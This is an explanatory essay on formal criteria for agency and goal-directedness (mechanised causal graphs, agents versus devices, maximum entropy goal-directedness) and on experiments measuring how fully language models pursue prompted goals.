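for every ordered pair of variables W, V (object-level or mechanism):
    hold all other variables fixed
    if some change to W changes V: draw W → V

for every arrow M_W → M_V between mechanisms:
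    cut W's children off from W
    if some change to M_W still changes M_V: mark the arrow as terminal
    cut V's children off from V
    if some change to M_W still changes M_V: remove the mark
```

Algorithm 2 turns this graph into an influence diagram:

```
for every terminal edge M_W → M_V:
    label V a decision and W a utility
label all remaining variables chance
give the same colour to decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect
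```

For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from M_U to M_D. D is therefore a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, as in the original diagram. The original toy has no arrows between mechanisms, so all three of its variables are chance variables and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

The colours matter when there is more than one decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an AI system that acts twice, while a human can override each action. The system's first choice, D₁, affects the world only through X₁, the action actually carried out. The best choice usually depends on how the human overrides, so the rule for D₁ responds to the mechanism for X₁. But the terminal edges to the rules for D₁ and D₂ come from the same utility, so the two decisions get the same colour and belong to one agent.

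This example also shows why mechanisms should be kept separate from object-level variables. In an earlier diagram, Langlois and Everitt drew the system's policy as if it were an object-level variable, with an arrow into it from the override. A reader could easily conclude that the system, before acting, sees whether the human has overridden it. In the mechanised graph, the arrow runs from one mechanism to another, which means only that the system's rule depends on how overrides work.

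### Working back from the labels

Algorithm 3 goes in the opposite direction, from a labelled diagram to the arrows between mechanisms that the experiments should reveal if the labels are right. A modeller can use it to check a proposed diagram by asking whether the system would adapt in all the ways those arrows imply.

The algorithm builds on strategic relevance, a concept from *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001). The paper introduced influence diagrams with several agents to make equilibria easier to compute. It helps to know which decisions can be worked out without first knowing how the others will be made. Koller and Milch say that a decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if a rule for D can be optimal under one rule for D′ but not under another, while the rules for all other decisions stay the same.

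In one of their examples, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view of the ocean. She could poison the tree. Bob wouldn't see her do it, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Whether the poison is likely to work depends on when Bob would call the doctor, so Alice's decision relies on Bob's. His doesn't rely on hers, because once he knows whether the tree is sick, learning how often she uses poison would not change his estimate of the tree's chances of survival.

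Koller and Milch also show how to find such dependences from the graph alone. They add an extra parent to D′ to represent its rule, and assume that the agent making decision D knows D and all its parents. D′ is *s-reachable* from D if the extra parent could still carry information about that agent's utilities downstream of D. If D′ is not s-reachable, D never relies on it. Otherwise, D relies on it for at least some choice of probabilities and utilities, though perhaps not the actual ones.

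Interpreting a decision can require knowing the rule used to make it. Suppose one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees the bet but not the card. The second player needs to know the first player's rule for betting, because a bet from someone who bets on every card gives no information about the card.

Algorithm 3 applies the same criterion to chance and utility variables:

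```
give every variable V a mechanism M_V, with an arrow M_V → V
for every decision D and every other variable V:
    if V is s-reachable from D: draw M_V → M_D
    if V is a utility of the same agent, and a path leads from D to V
        without passing through another of that agent's utilities:
        mark M_V → M_D as terminal
```

In the mouse's diagram, an extra parent of X affects X, and through it U, even when D is known. An extra parent of U also affects U when D is known. The algorithm therefore draws arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D and marks only the arrow from M_U as terminal, which matches the experiments.

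Kenton and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their main theorem, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a labelled diagram gives back the original diagram. The round trip can fail when it starts from a mechanised graph, because the mechanism of a chance variable may respond to another mechanism, which an influence diagram cannot represent.

### What the correctness theorem proves

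The main theorem assumes that the system really has certain decisions and utilities, and states that Algorithms 1 and 2 will then recover the arrows, the labels and the grouping into agents. It needs five assumptions. The short names below are not from the paper:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Separate agents | Link each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected group of variables must then be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility. |
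| Optimal play | Whatever lasting changes the experimenter makes, every agent responds with the best policy in every situation it could face. |
| Fixed tie-breaks | An agent with several equally good rules always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. |
| No other adapters | Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges. |
| Full control | The experimenter can make any variable any deterministic function of its parents. |

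The first step of the proof is to identify the information links, the arrows from what an agent observes to its decision. If the agent ignores an observation, the causal graph lacks the link from that observation. Full control lets the experimenter impose a decision rule that uses every observation, which makes the missing links appear.

Next, the proof shows that every decision gets its label. The assumption of separate agents guarantees a path from a decision D to one of the agent's own utilities, U. Because the experimenter has full control, she can make each variable on this path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0. She also makes all other variables ignore D. Since the agent plays optimally, it sets D to 1. When the experimenter reverses the function for U, so that D = 0 gives the higher utility, the agent switches to 0. It would do so even if U affected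 nothing else, so the arrow from M_U to M_D meets the first condition for a terminal edge. If the experimenter instead cuts D off from its children, all rules for D become equally good. Fixed tie-breaks then ensure that the agent keeps the same rule whatever happens to U, which satisfies the second condition. D therefore gets the label "decision" and U the label "utility".

The same reasoning shows why other variables are not labelled utilities. Suppose W is not a utility and the experimenter has cut its children off from it. A change to M_W then affects only W, which no agent values, so expected utilities stay the same. If agents play optimally and break ties in a fixed way, no decision rule changes, so M_W has no outgoing terminal edge. The grouping into agents follows from the assumption of separate agents.

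The proof must also show that chance variables don't get the label "decision", and for this it relies on the assumption that only decision variables adapt. The theorem therefore proves that the tests find the agents in a system where nothing else would pass them, not that everything that passes the tests is an agent. It also gives no support to the claim that adapting for the sake of an outcome is enough for agency, because that claim comes from the definition.

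An experiment could easily go wrong without fixed tie-breaks. When a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, both directions are equally good. If the mouse happened to switch from right to left just after the experimenter changed the ice, she might conclude that it cared about its position for its own sake.

The assumption that the mouse plays optimally is also a strong one. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure will still find a decision. The model must include the utility, or a variable on the path to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions alone, however, the procedure may also find decisions that aren't there. It can also miss dependences if the experimenter chooses the wrong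 changes. For example, if she only scatters grit on the ice, going right is still best, so she would see no response and wrongly conclude that the ice made no difference to the mouse's rule.

The paper's 2023 journal version has a more careful abstract, reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The first qualification matters because adding or removing a variable can change the labels of the others, as a thermometer example will show later.

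### A human and a robot with the same utility

Of the five assumptions, Kenton and colleagues worry most about that of separate agents, because it excludes cases that people want to model. One is the assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences, θ, it cannot observe. The human knows θ and makes two decisions, H₁ and H₂. The robot can observe what the human does and makes two decisions of its own, R₁ and R₂. All four decisions affect a single utility, U, which the human and the robot share.

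Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 would produce the right mechanised graph for this game. All four decision rules adapt to the shared utility for its own sake, so each has a terminal edge from M_U. Algorithm 2 then correctly labels the four decisions and the utility. But it gives them all the same colour, because the terminal edges connect them through U, and so it treats the human and the robot as one agent.

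The merged diagram leaves out the reason the human and the robot need to communicate. A single agent that knew θ when choosing H₁ and remembered it would have nothing left to find out when choosing R₁. The robot still has something to find out, and the purpose of the game is to study how it can learn from the human's behaviour. This objection applies even if a human and a robot with exactly the same goal are a team, and a team can be an agent, as some researchers say of football teams.

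Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might help to separate them. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules never form a cycle. In the assistance game the arrows do form a cycle, because the human's best rule depends on how the robot will interpret the human's actions, and the robot's best rule depends on what those actions reveal about θ, just as the second card player needs to know when the first one bets. If the algorithm found such a cycle within one supposed agent, it could split that agent in two. This would not always work, because a single agent that forgot θ between its decisions could produce the same cycle.

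The separate-agents condition also fails when an agent's act doesn't causally affect its own utility. In that case, the procedure labels the act a chance variable. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what counts as a free choice, which a later section discusses.

### The cost of the experiments

Algorithm 1 requires a large number of experiments. In each one, the experimenter sets all variables except one and observes the remaining one. The mouse example has only three object-level variables and three mechanisms, but it requires 640 different experiments even if all the mechanisms are deterministic. With ten two-valued variables, eight of which have two parents each, there are about 35 trillion ways to set the variables and their mechanisms.

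An experimenter who knows something about the system needs far fewer experiments. Since the mouse can't adapt to changes in a single run, its rule can depend only on M_X and M_U. Each of these has four deterministic settings, so 16 experiments are enough to find the arrows into M_D. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient discovery methods exist, though they usually need stronger assumptions. Each experiment still takes as long as the mouse needs to settle into a new habit. Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations.

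Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised a more basic difficulty in the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' summary on the AI Alignment Forum. The definition works well if somebody has already divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with that division. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that the division follows naturally if the situation repeats.

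The paper illustrates this with an algorithm that repeatedly picks a lever on a slot machine (X) and receives a payout (U). Its rule for picking in the second round depends on the lever it picked in the first round and the payout it received. If we leave the first round's lever and payout out of the graph, the machine's payout mechanism directly affects the algorithm's second-round rule. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds gives an arrow from M_U to M_X. The arrow is terminal, so the choice of lever is a decision and the payout is a utility. The modeller only had to know which events repeat. Carey's difficulty remains for situations that happen once, and for systems where it is unclear what counts as a policy.

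On how much work the experiment would take, Everitt replied that no procedure can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that producing such a list was not the main purpose. For Everitt, the experiment is valuable because somebody could run it in principle. This gives claims about agents a definite meaning, which often helps people think clearly even when they can't run it.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a firm cut its price to ruin a rival. She can't rerun the market, but she can ask what the firm would have charged if its price had affected the rival differently. If it would have charged the same price regardless, the rival's losses were a side effect. If it would have charged a different price, but only because driving the rival out would let it raise prices later, the losses were a means to profit. They were a utility only if the firm would have taken them into account even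 with nothing to gain from the rival's exit. The firm's internal emails, or its prices in towns where it has no rival, could be evidence of which explanation is right.

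## The view that a decision is a variable that a goal helps to predict

Often an observer cannot change an action's consequences to see whether the action changes, for example when the only evidence is an hour of film of a mouse. People still ascribe goals on such evidence, and Dennett argued that they are justified when doing so helps them predict behavior. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what is rational given the beliefs and desires it probably has. An observer who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

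If predictive success also justifies the labels in an influence diagram, then a label can be more or less justified, whereas an arrow between mechanisms is either terminal or not.

The hypothesis that a system has a goal also needs to be compared with an alternative, because people can describe almost anything as wanting something. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game go, is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short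 and predicts the network's moves fairly well.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that says directly what the system does in each situation. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, averages the probability that each group gives to the observed behaviour, and starts with even odds between the groups. Bayes' rule then gives

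```
P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]
```

They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Each time, the experimenters chose a route for the triangle and computed how surprising it would be under each hypothesis, measured as minus the natural logarithm of its probability:

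| Route | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| along the walls, turning when blocked | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The hypothesis with the lower number is more probable. For the straight route, the difference is about 6.9, which gives odds of roughly 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds are even higher for the clumsy route to the blue balloon, nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The probability that a device produced the random moves is 0.92, but neither hypothesis predicts them well. The calculation only compares the two hypotheses, so a high probability for one may just mean that the other is worse.

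The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned back for the green one. The surprise was 92.1 for agents that keep one goal throughout and 64.5 for devices, so the triangle was classified as a device. When the experimenters allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the surprise for agents fell to 30.3, and the triangle was classified as an agent.

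Kenton and colleagues object that this approach fails when a system has only a few possible behaviours. "It always goes right" describes the mouse on ice about as briefly as "it goes where the cheese usually is", so mentioning the goal has no advantage. They also object that the approach is based only on what a system actually does, so people using it may mistake an accidental fit for an aim, as with the rock that happens to block a pipe.

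A better example than the rock, whose description as a device ("it stays the same size") is already very short, is a wind-up toy whose gears happen to take it through a maze by the shortest route to the cheese. A mechanical description has to list every turn, while the goal is much shorter to state, so the toy would count as an agent under the calculation. Yet it would make the same turns if someone moved the cheese. Such accidents are rare, though. If a toy follows a long and efficient route, somebody's goal probably explains it, even if that goal was the toymaker's.

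### Every behaviour is optimal for something

The rival hypothesis is necessary because asking only whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal would exclude almost nothing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows this for systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, when the observer can choose both the goal and the environment that the system "believes" it is in. Every deterministic policy is then the only optimal policy for some such choice. The proof, in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does permanently rules out success. For example, the wind-up toy's behaviour is optimal in an environment where a single step to the left would make success impossible.

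McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for anyone hoping to recognise agents by their behaviour. They also admit that their framework doesn't determine which of the many possible goals is the most natural or useful one to ascribe. Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer, because they limit the goals to four balloons. In a more general version, they give less weight to goals that take longer to describe. The toy's strange goal takes at least as long to describe as the toy's movements, so treating the toy as an agent has no advantage over treating it as a device.

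Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has only partial evidence about the state of the world.) They read each internal state as a belief about an imagined world. The reading is consistent if every input moves the machine to a state that represents the belief given by Bayes' rule, and its output is always the best action given its current belief. In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher, which is the optimal rule for a decision problem already in the literature.

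A machine can pass this test with false beliefs, as long as they are consistent, because the imagined world need not resemble the real one. But its updating must be exactly correct, so probably no real mouse would pass. The test also requires full knowledge of the machine's workings. Someone with that knowledge can already predict the machine without ascribing a goal to it, so passing doesn't show that the goal is useful for prediction in Dennett's sense.

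### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues apply the comparison to causal graphs. They pick a variable D that might be a decision and a utility U that it might be optimising, then measure how much better they can predict D by assuming it optimises U than by guessing uniformly at random. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

The hypothesis has to allow for agents that make mistakes. If it predicted only optimal behaviour, a mouse that went the wrong way once would refute it. So MacDermott and colleagues construct a model policy for every achievable level of expected utility. Each policy is as random as possible given its expected utility, so the only assumption about the agent is how well it does. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of −log π(d | parents of D), which is highest when all options are equally likely.

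```
Π(U, u) = the policies with the highest entropy among those whose expected utility is u
Π(U)    = all these policies together, for every u that some policy can attain

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π(U) of
           E_π [ sum over decisions D of ( log π′(D | parents of D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]
```

Here π is the policy the system follows, n_D is the number of options at D, and the logarithms are natural. The first term in the sum measures how well the model policy π′ predicts what the system does, and the second subtracts the score a random guess would get.

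When there is a single decision, every model policy chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, parents of D]), where β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. A negative β makes worse options more likely.

Take the mouse on dry ground, which sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, each with probability 0.5. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and that U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The calculation runs as follows:

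1. The mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
2. A model policy goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The one that predicts the mouse best has the same expected utility as the mouse, so this probability must be 0.8. That gives e^2β = 4, or β = log 2.
3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Under a random guess it is log 0.5 = −0.69.
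5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and it scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no accident either, and they note that one could negate the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

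They prove that MEG has three properties:

- Multiplying U by any number except 0, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This is desirable because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. An existing method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, uses a similar model of behaviour. If one simply inserted a known utility into it, with β fixed at 1, doubling U would raise the average log probability for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018.
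- The score is never below 0, which is the score of a uniformly random policy. It is never above the sum of log n_D over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one (or the only worst one). One choice between left and right can yield at most 0.69, and ten such choices 6.9, because a longer series of choices gives more evidence.
- If D has no causal influence on U, the score is 0. All policies then have the same expected utility, so Π(U) contains only the most random policy of all, which predicts no better than a random guess.

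### The mouse and the toy again

MEG distinguishes the mouse from the wind-up toy in some models but not in others. In the original example of the mouse on ice, D has two values and no parents. Each level of expected utility then belongs to exactly one policy, so every policy is in Π(U) and the hypothesis can fit any behaviour. The policy "always right" scores 0.69 for both the mouse and the toy. Kenton and colleagues raised this difficulty about systems with few possible behaviours.

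The model does better if it includes the location of the cheese, S, as a parent of D. If the cheese is equally often on either side, the toy moves towards it half the time and scores 0, while a mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69. But if the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, the toy moves towards it in 90 per cent of runs and scores 0.37, an accidental success like the rock's.

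MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was observed, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that future work could compute MEG on data from interventions, such as those in *Discovering Agents*. The toy shows how this could help. Suppose an experimenter keeps the cheese mostly on the right for a hundred runs and then mostly on the left for another hundred. Over all the runs, the toy moves towards the cheese half the time, so its score falls to 0. A mouse that can't see the cheese but learns at once which side is better still moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, so its score stays at 0.37.

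### When the goal is unknown

Somebody may suspect that a recommender system is changing its users' preferences but not know in what direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to such cases by computing the score for every utility function in some class and taking the highest. The class can include all functions of some target variables, T. Scale doesn't matter, so if T is only whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three functions to consider: the mouse likes getting the cheese, dislikes it, or doesn't care.

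The score depends heavily on the choice of T. If T included the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. This is McGregor and colleagues' construction again, and it would make a language model's score with respect to the text it writes uninformative. If T leaves out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, suppose a robot fetches a red cup or a blue cup, whichever its owner asks for, and the owner asks for each equally often. The robot scores 0 with respect to the cup's colour alone, but 0.69 with respect to the colour and the request together. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score need not mean that there is no goal.

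### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff that runs along the top row. At each step, wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

They computed each score in two ways. For the known utility, they used the actual reward. For the unknown utility, they represented a utility function over squares with a small neural network and adjusted it to predict the agent's behaviour as well as possible. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

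In the first experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy except that it acted at random with probability ε. Some of the results were:

| ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the behaviour becomes more random, as they should. The known-utility score is surprisingly low even at ε = 0.1, given that the fully optimal policy scores 37.8. This is probably because the model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent was as likely to slip next to the cliff as anywhere else. Even a few steps off the cliff make reward optimisation a poor prediction of the agent's behaviour.

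In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The known-utility score therefore falls overall, although it rises slightly at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. An analyst who took the highest-scoring utility as the label would conclude that the agent wanted something narrower than what its designers rewarded.

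These experiments are small and ran on a laptop. The method also requires running different policies in the environment, so a film of a mouse isn't enough without a good model of the maze.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, attack this approach with variations on the mouse.

In one, the grid contains no cheese. All strategies for getting cheese are then equally good, so wandering about is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a definition based on optimality would therefore ascribe to an agent any goal it cannot influence. MEG doesn't do this, because every policy has the same expected utility, so Π(U) contains only the uniform policy and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

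They have a point, because a hungry mouse searching a maze with no cheese scores 0, the same as a mouse that has never cared for cheese. The score also changes abruptly when the chance of cheese reaches zero. If the mouse always heads for the place where cheese would be, and the chance that there is any is one in a thousand, it scores the full 0.69, since the scale of the utility doesn't matter. If that chance falls to zero, the score drops to 0, although the mouse may behave exactly as before.

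Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case. It does handle it if D stands for an attempt to move that has no effect, because D then doesn't influence U. It also handles it if D is the stone's movement and "stay" is its only value, because the highest possible score is then log 1 = 0. But suppose the modeller gives D the values left, right and stay, because a person could push the stone either way. Moving to the cheese is worth 1, and the other two options are each worth −1. The stone always stays. The model policy that predicts this best never goes to the cheese and picks evenly between the other two options, so it gives "stay" a probability of 1/2, while a random guess gives it 1/3. The stone's score is log(1/2) − log(1/3) = 0.41, twice that of the mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five.

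With the optional minus sign, the score becomes −0.41, as if the stone were avoiding cheese. A modified form of the objection therefore still applies. MEG compares what a system did with the other values of D. It assumes that the system could have produced those values, and the modeller has to know already whether that is true.

In the third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. The graph now has a path from D to U, so the theorem about variables that D doesn't influence doesn't strictly apply. The reasoning in its proof still applies because left and right have the same utility, so the score is again 0. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the answer depends on how one formalises the case, which is true when the utility is unknown. If T records only whether the mouse falls in, the score is 0. If T also records from which side, a mouse that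 always goes left scores 0.69, since some utility function assigns higher utility to falling in from the left.

An example with two mice raises a different problem. Both smell the same cheese, and each sees the other's move while making its own, so each move affects the other. A causal influence diagram does not allow such a cycle. A modeller could avoid it by dividing the moves into smaller steps, or by treating the second mouse's habits as part of the first mouse's environment, but the resulting score holds only while the second mouse keeps its habits. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This objection matters more in practice than the stone or the black hole, since most AI systems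 that people worry about act among people and other AI systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely one should specify a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. MEG can distinguish between such descriptions when they predict different behaviour, as it did in CliffWorld with four goal squares. If the mouse has only met one kind of cheese, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which fits the view that labels depend on the modeller's choice of variables.

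### Unwilling or unable

A mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five may not want it very much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own capability that an agent uses:

```
goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its capabilities − random result)
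```

With a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for none, the mouse's average result is 0.6 and a random mouse's is 0. If the mouse can always smell where the cheese is, its goal-directedness is 0.6/1 = 0.6. If it smells the correct location only 80 per cent of the time, 0.6 is the best it can do, and its goal-directedness is 1. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach might deal with the stone and the black hole. For both, however, the best result equals the random result, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score is arguably better than a score of 0, because there is nothing to observe.

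Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. In a separate test of how well each model could measure, they asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well in the larger task. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

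For example, suppose that with five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average, careful measuring would give 17.3 cm, and the model's towers average 16.4 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.4 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 1.4/2.3, or about 0.6.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then went ahead without doing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given configuration when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model, not just the task. In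 a further test, Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the experimenters told it to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could do.

All these models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking. The method assumes that a short task needs less motivation than a long one, since otherwise the short task would underestimate a model's ability. It also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short. The experimenters specified the models' utility and tested how well it explained their behavior, so a low score may mean that a model made little effort or that the experimenters misidentified its utility.

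*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives an example of a second influence on behaviour. The experimenters asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The experimenters suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An analyst who labelled only the goal square as a utility would predict most of the model's moves but few of its mistakes.

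The same study looked for mistakes that came from false beliefs. MEG can allow for false beliefs in the mouse with the unreliable nose if the causal model includes what the mouse smells instead of where the cheese is. A mouse that always follows its nose then scores 0.69, even if its nose is often wrong. For the language model, the experimenters trained a small neural network, called a probe, to extract a map of the grid from the language model's internal activations. The maps were about 70 per cent accurate and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the language model's wrong moves would have been right if the map had been correct.

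This suggests that many of the failures were failures of perception, although some moves must have matched by luck, since one or two of the four directions are usually optimal. Also, the fact that a probe can read a map does not show that the model uses it. When the experimenters altered the activations at a single layer, at positions like those the probe had read, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the experimenters altered all the layers at once, either at the part of the prompt that describes the grid or just before the model gave its move.

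## The view that the labels depend on which variables are modelled

An experimenter testing whether a mouse adapts must start with a list of variables, and so must an observer scoring how well a goal predicts the mouse's behaviour. Neither method supplies the list, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the list affects the result. The same variable can be classified as a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on which other variables the modeller includes.

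### One thermometer, three graphs

Their example has three variables. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer gives a correct reading or not (C). The arrows run B → T → C.

To make this concrete, suppose there are only two blueprints, one for a Celsius thermometer and one for a Fahrenheit thermometer. A reading is correct if the thermometer has the scale that its users expect. The workshop normally builds what the blueprint shows, but it could have the opposite convention and build the other kind. The designer knows the workshop's convention and the users' scale, and she wants correct readings:

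| Workshop's convention | Users' scale | The designer draws | The workshop builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | Celsius | Celsius | Celsius |
| normal | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit |
| opposite | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
| opposite | Fahrenheit | Celsius | Fahrenheit |

The first modeller includes all three variables, with the workshop's convention as the mechanism variable M_T and the users' scale as M_C. The designer responds to both. She would have no reason to care about the convention if correct readings no longer depended on the thermometer, so the arrow from M_T to her decision rule is not terminal, but the arrow from M_C is. B is therefore a decision, C is a utility and T is a chance variable.

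The second modeller leaves out the blueprint. Her graph, T → C, does not represent the workshop's convention, so M_T is the probability that the workshop builds one kind of thermometer or the other. The last column of the table shows that M_T follows the users' scale under either convention. T therefore adapts for the sake of C, which makes T a decision and C a utility. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable because somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer to get correct readings.

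The third modeller leaves out whether the reading is correct, which gives the graph B → T. The blueprint still responds to the workshop's convention. To check whether the designer cares about the thermometer for its own sake, the modeller would have to cut the thermometer off from its effects. The graph contains no such effects, so the arrow counts as terminal, which makes B a decision and T a utility.

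| Variables in the graph | B | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T, C | decision | chance | utility |
| T, C | – | decision | utility |
| B, T | decision | utility | – |

The first two modellers use M_T for different things, so they don't really disagree about whether the thermometer's mechanism responds to the users' scale. The first means the relation between blueprint and thermometer, which stays the same when the users switch to Fahrenheit, while the second means the overall distribution of thermometers, which changes. The third modeller means the same by M_T as the first, but "for its own sake" now means only "not for the sake of anything else in this graph".

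### When a variable is missing

Kenton and colleagues state the general rule that if a graph omits a utility but includes some of its parents, those parents get the label "utility". Likewise, if it omits a decision but includes some of its children, those children get the label "decision".

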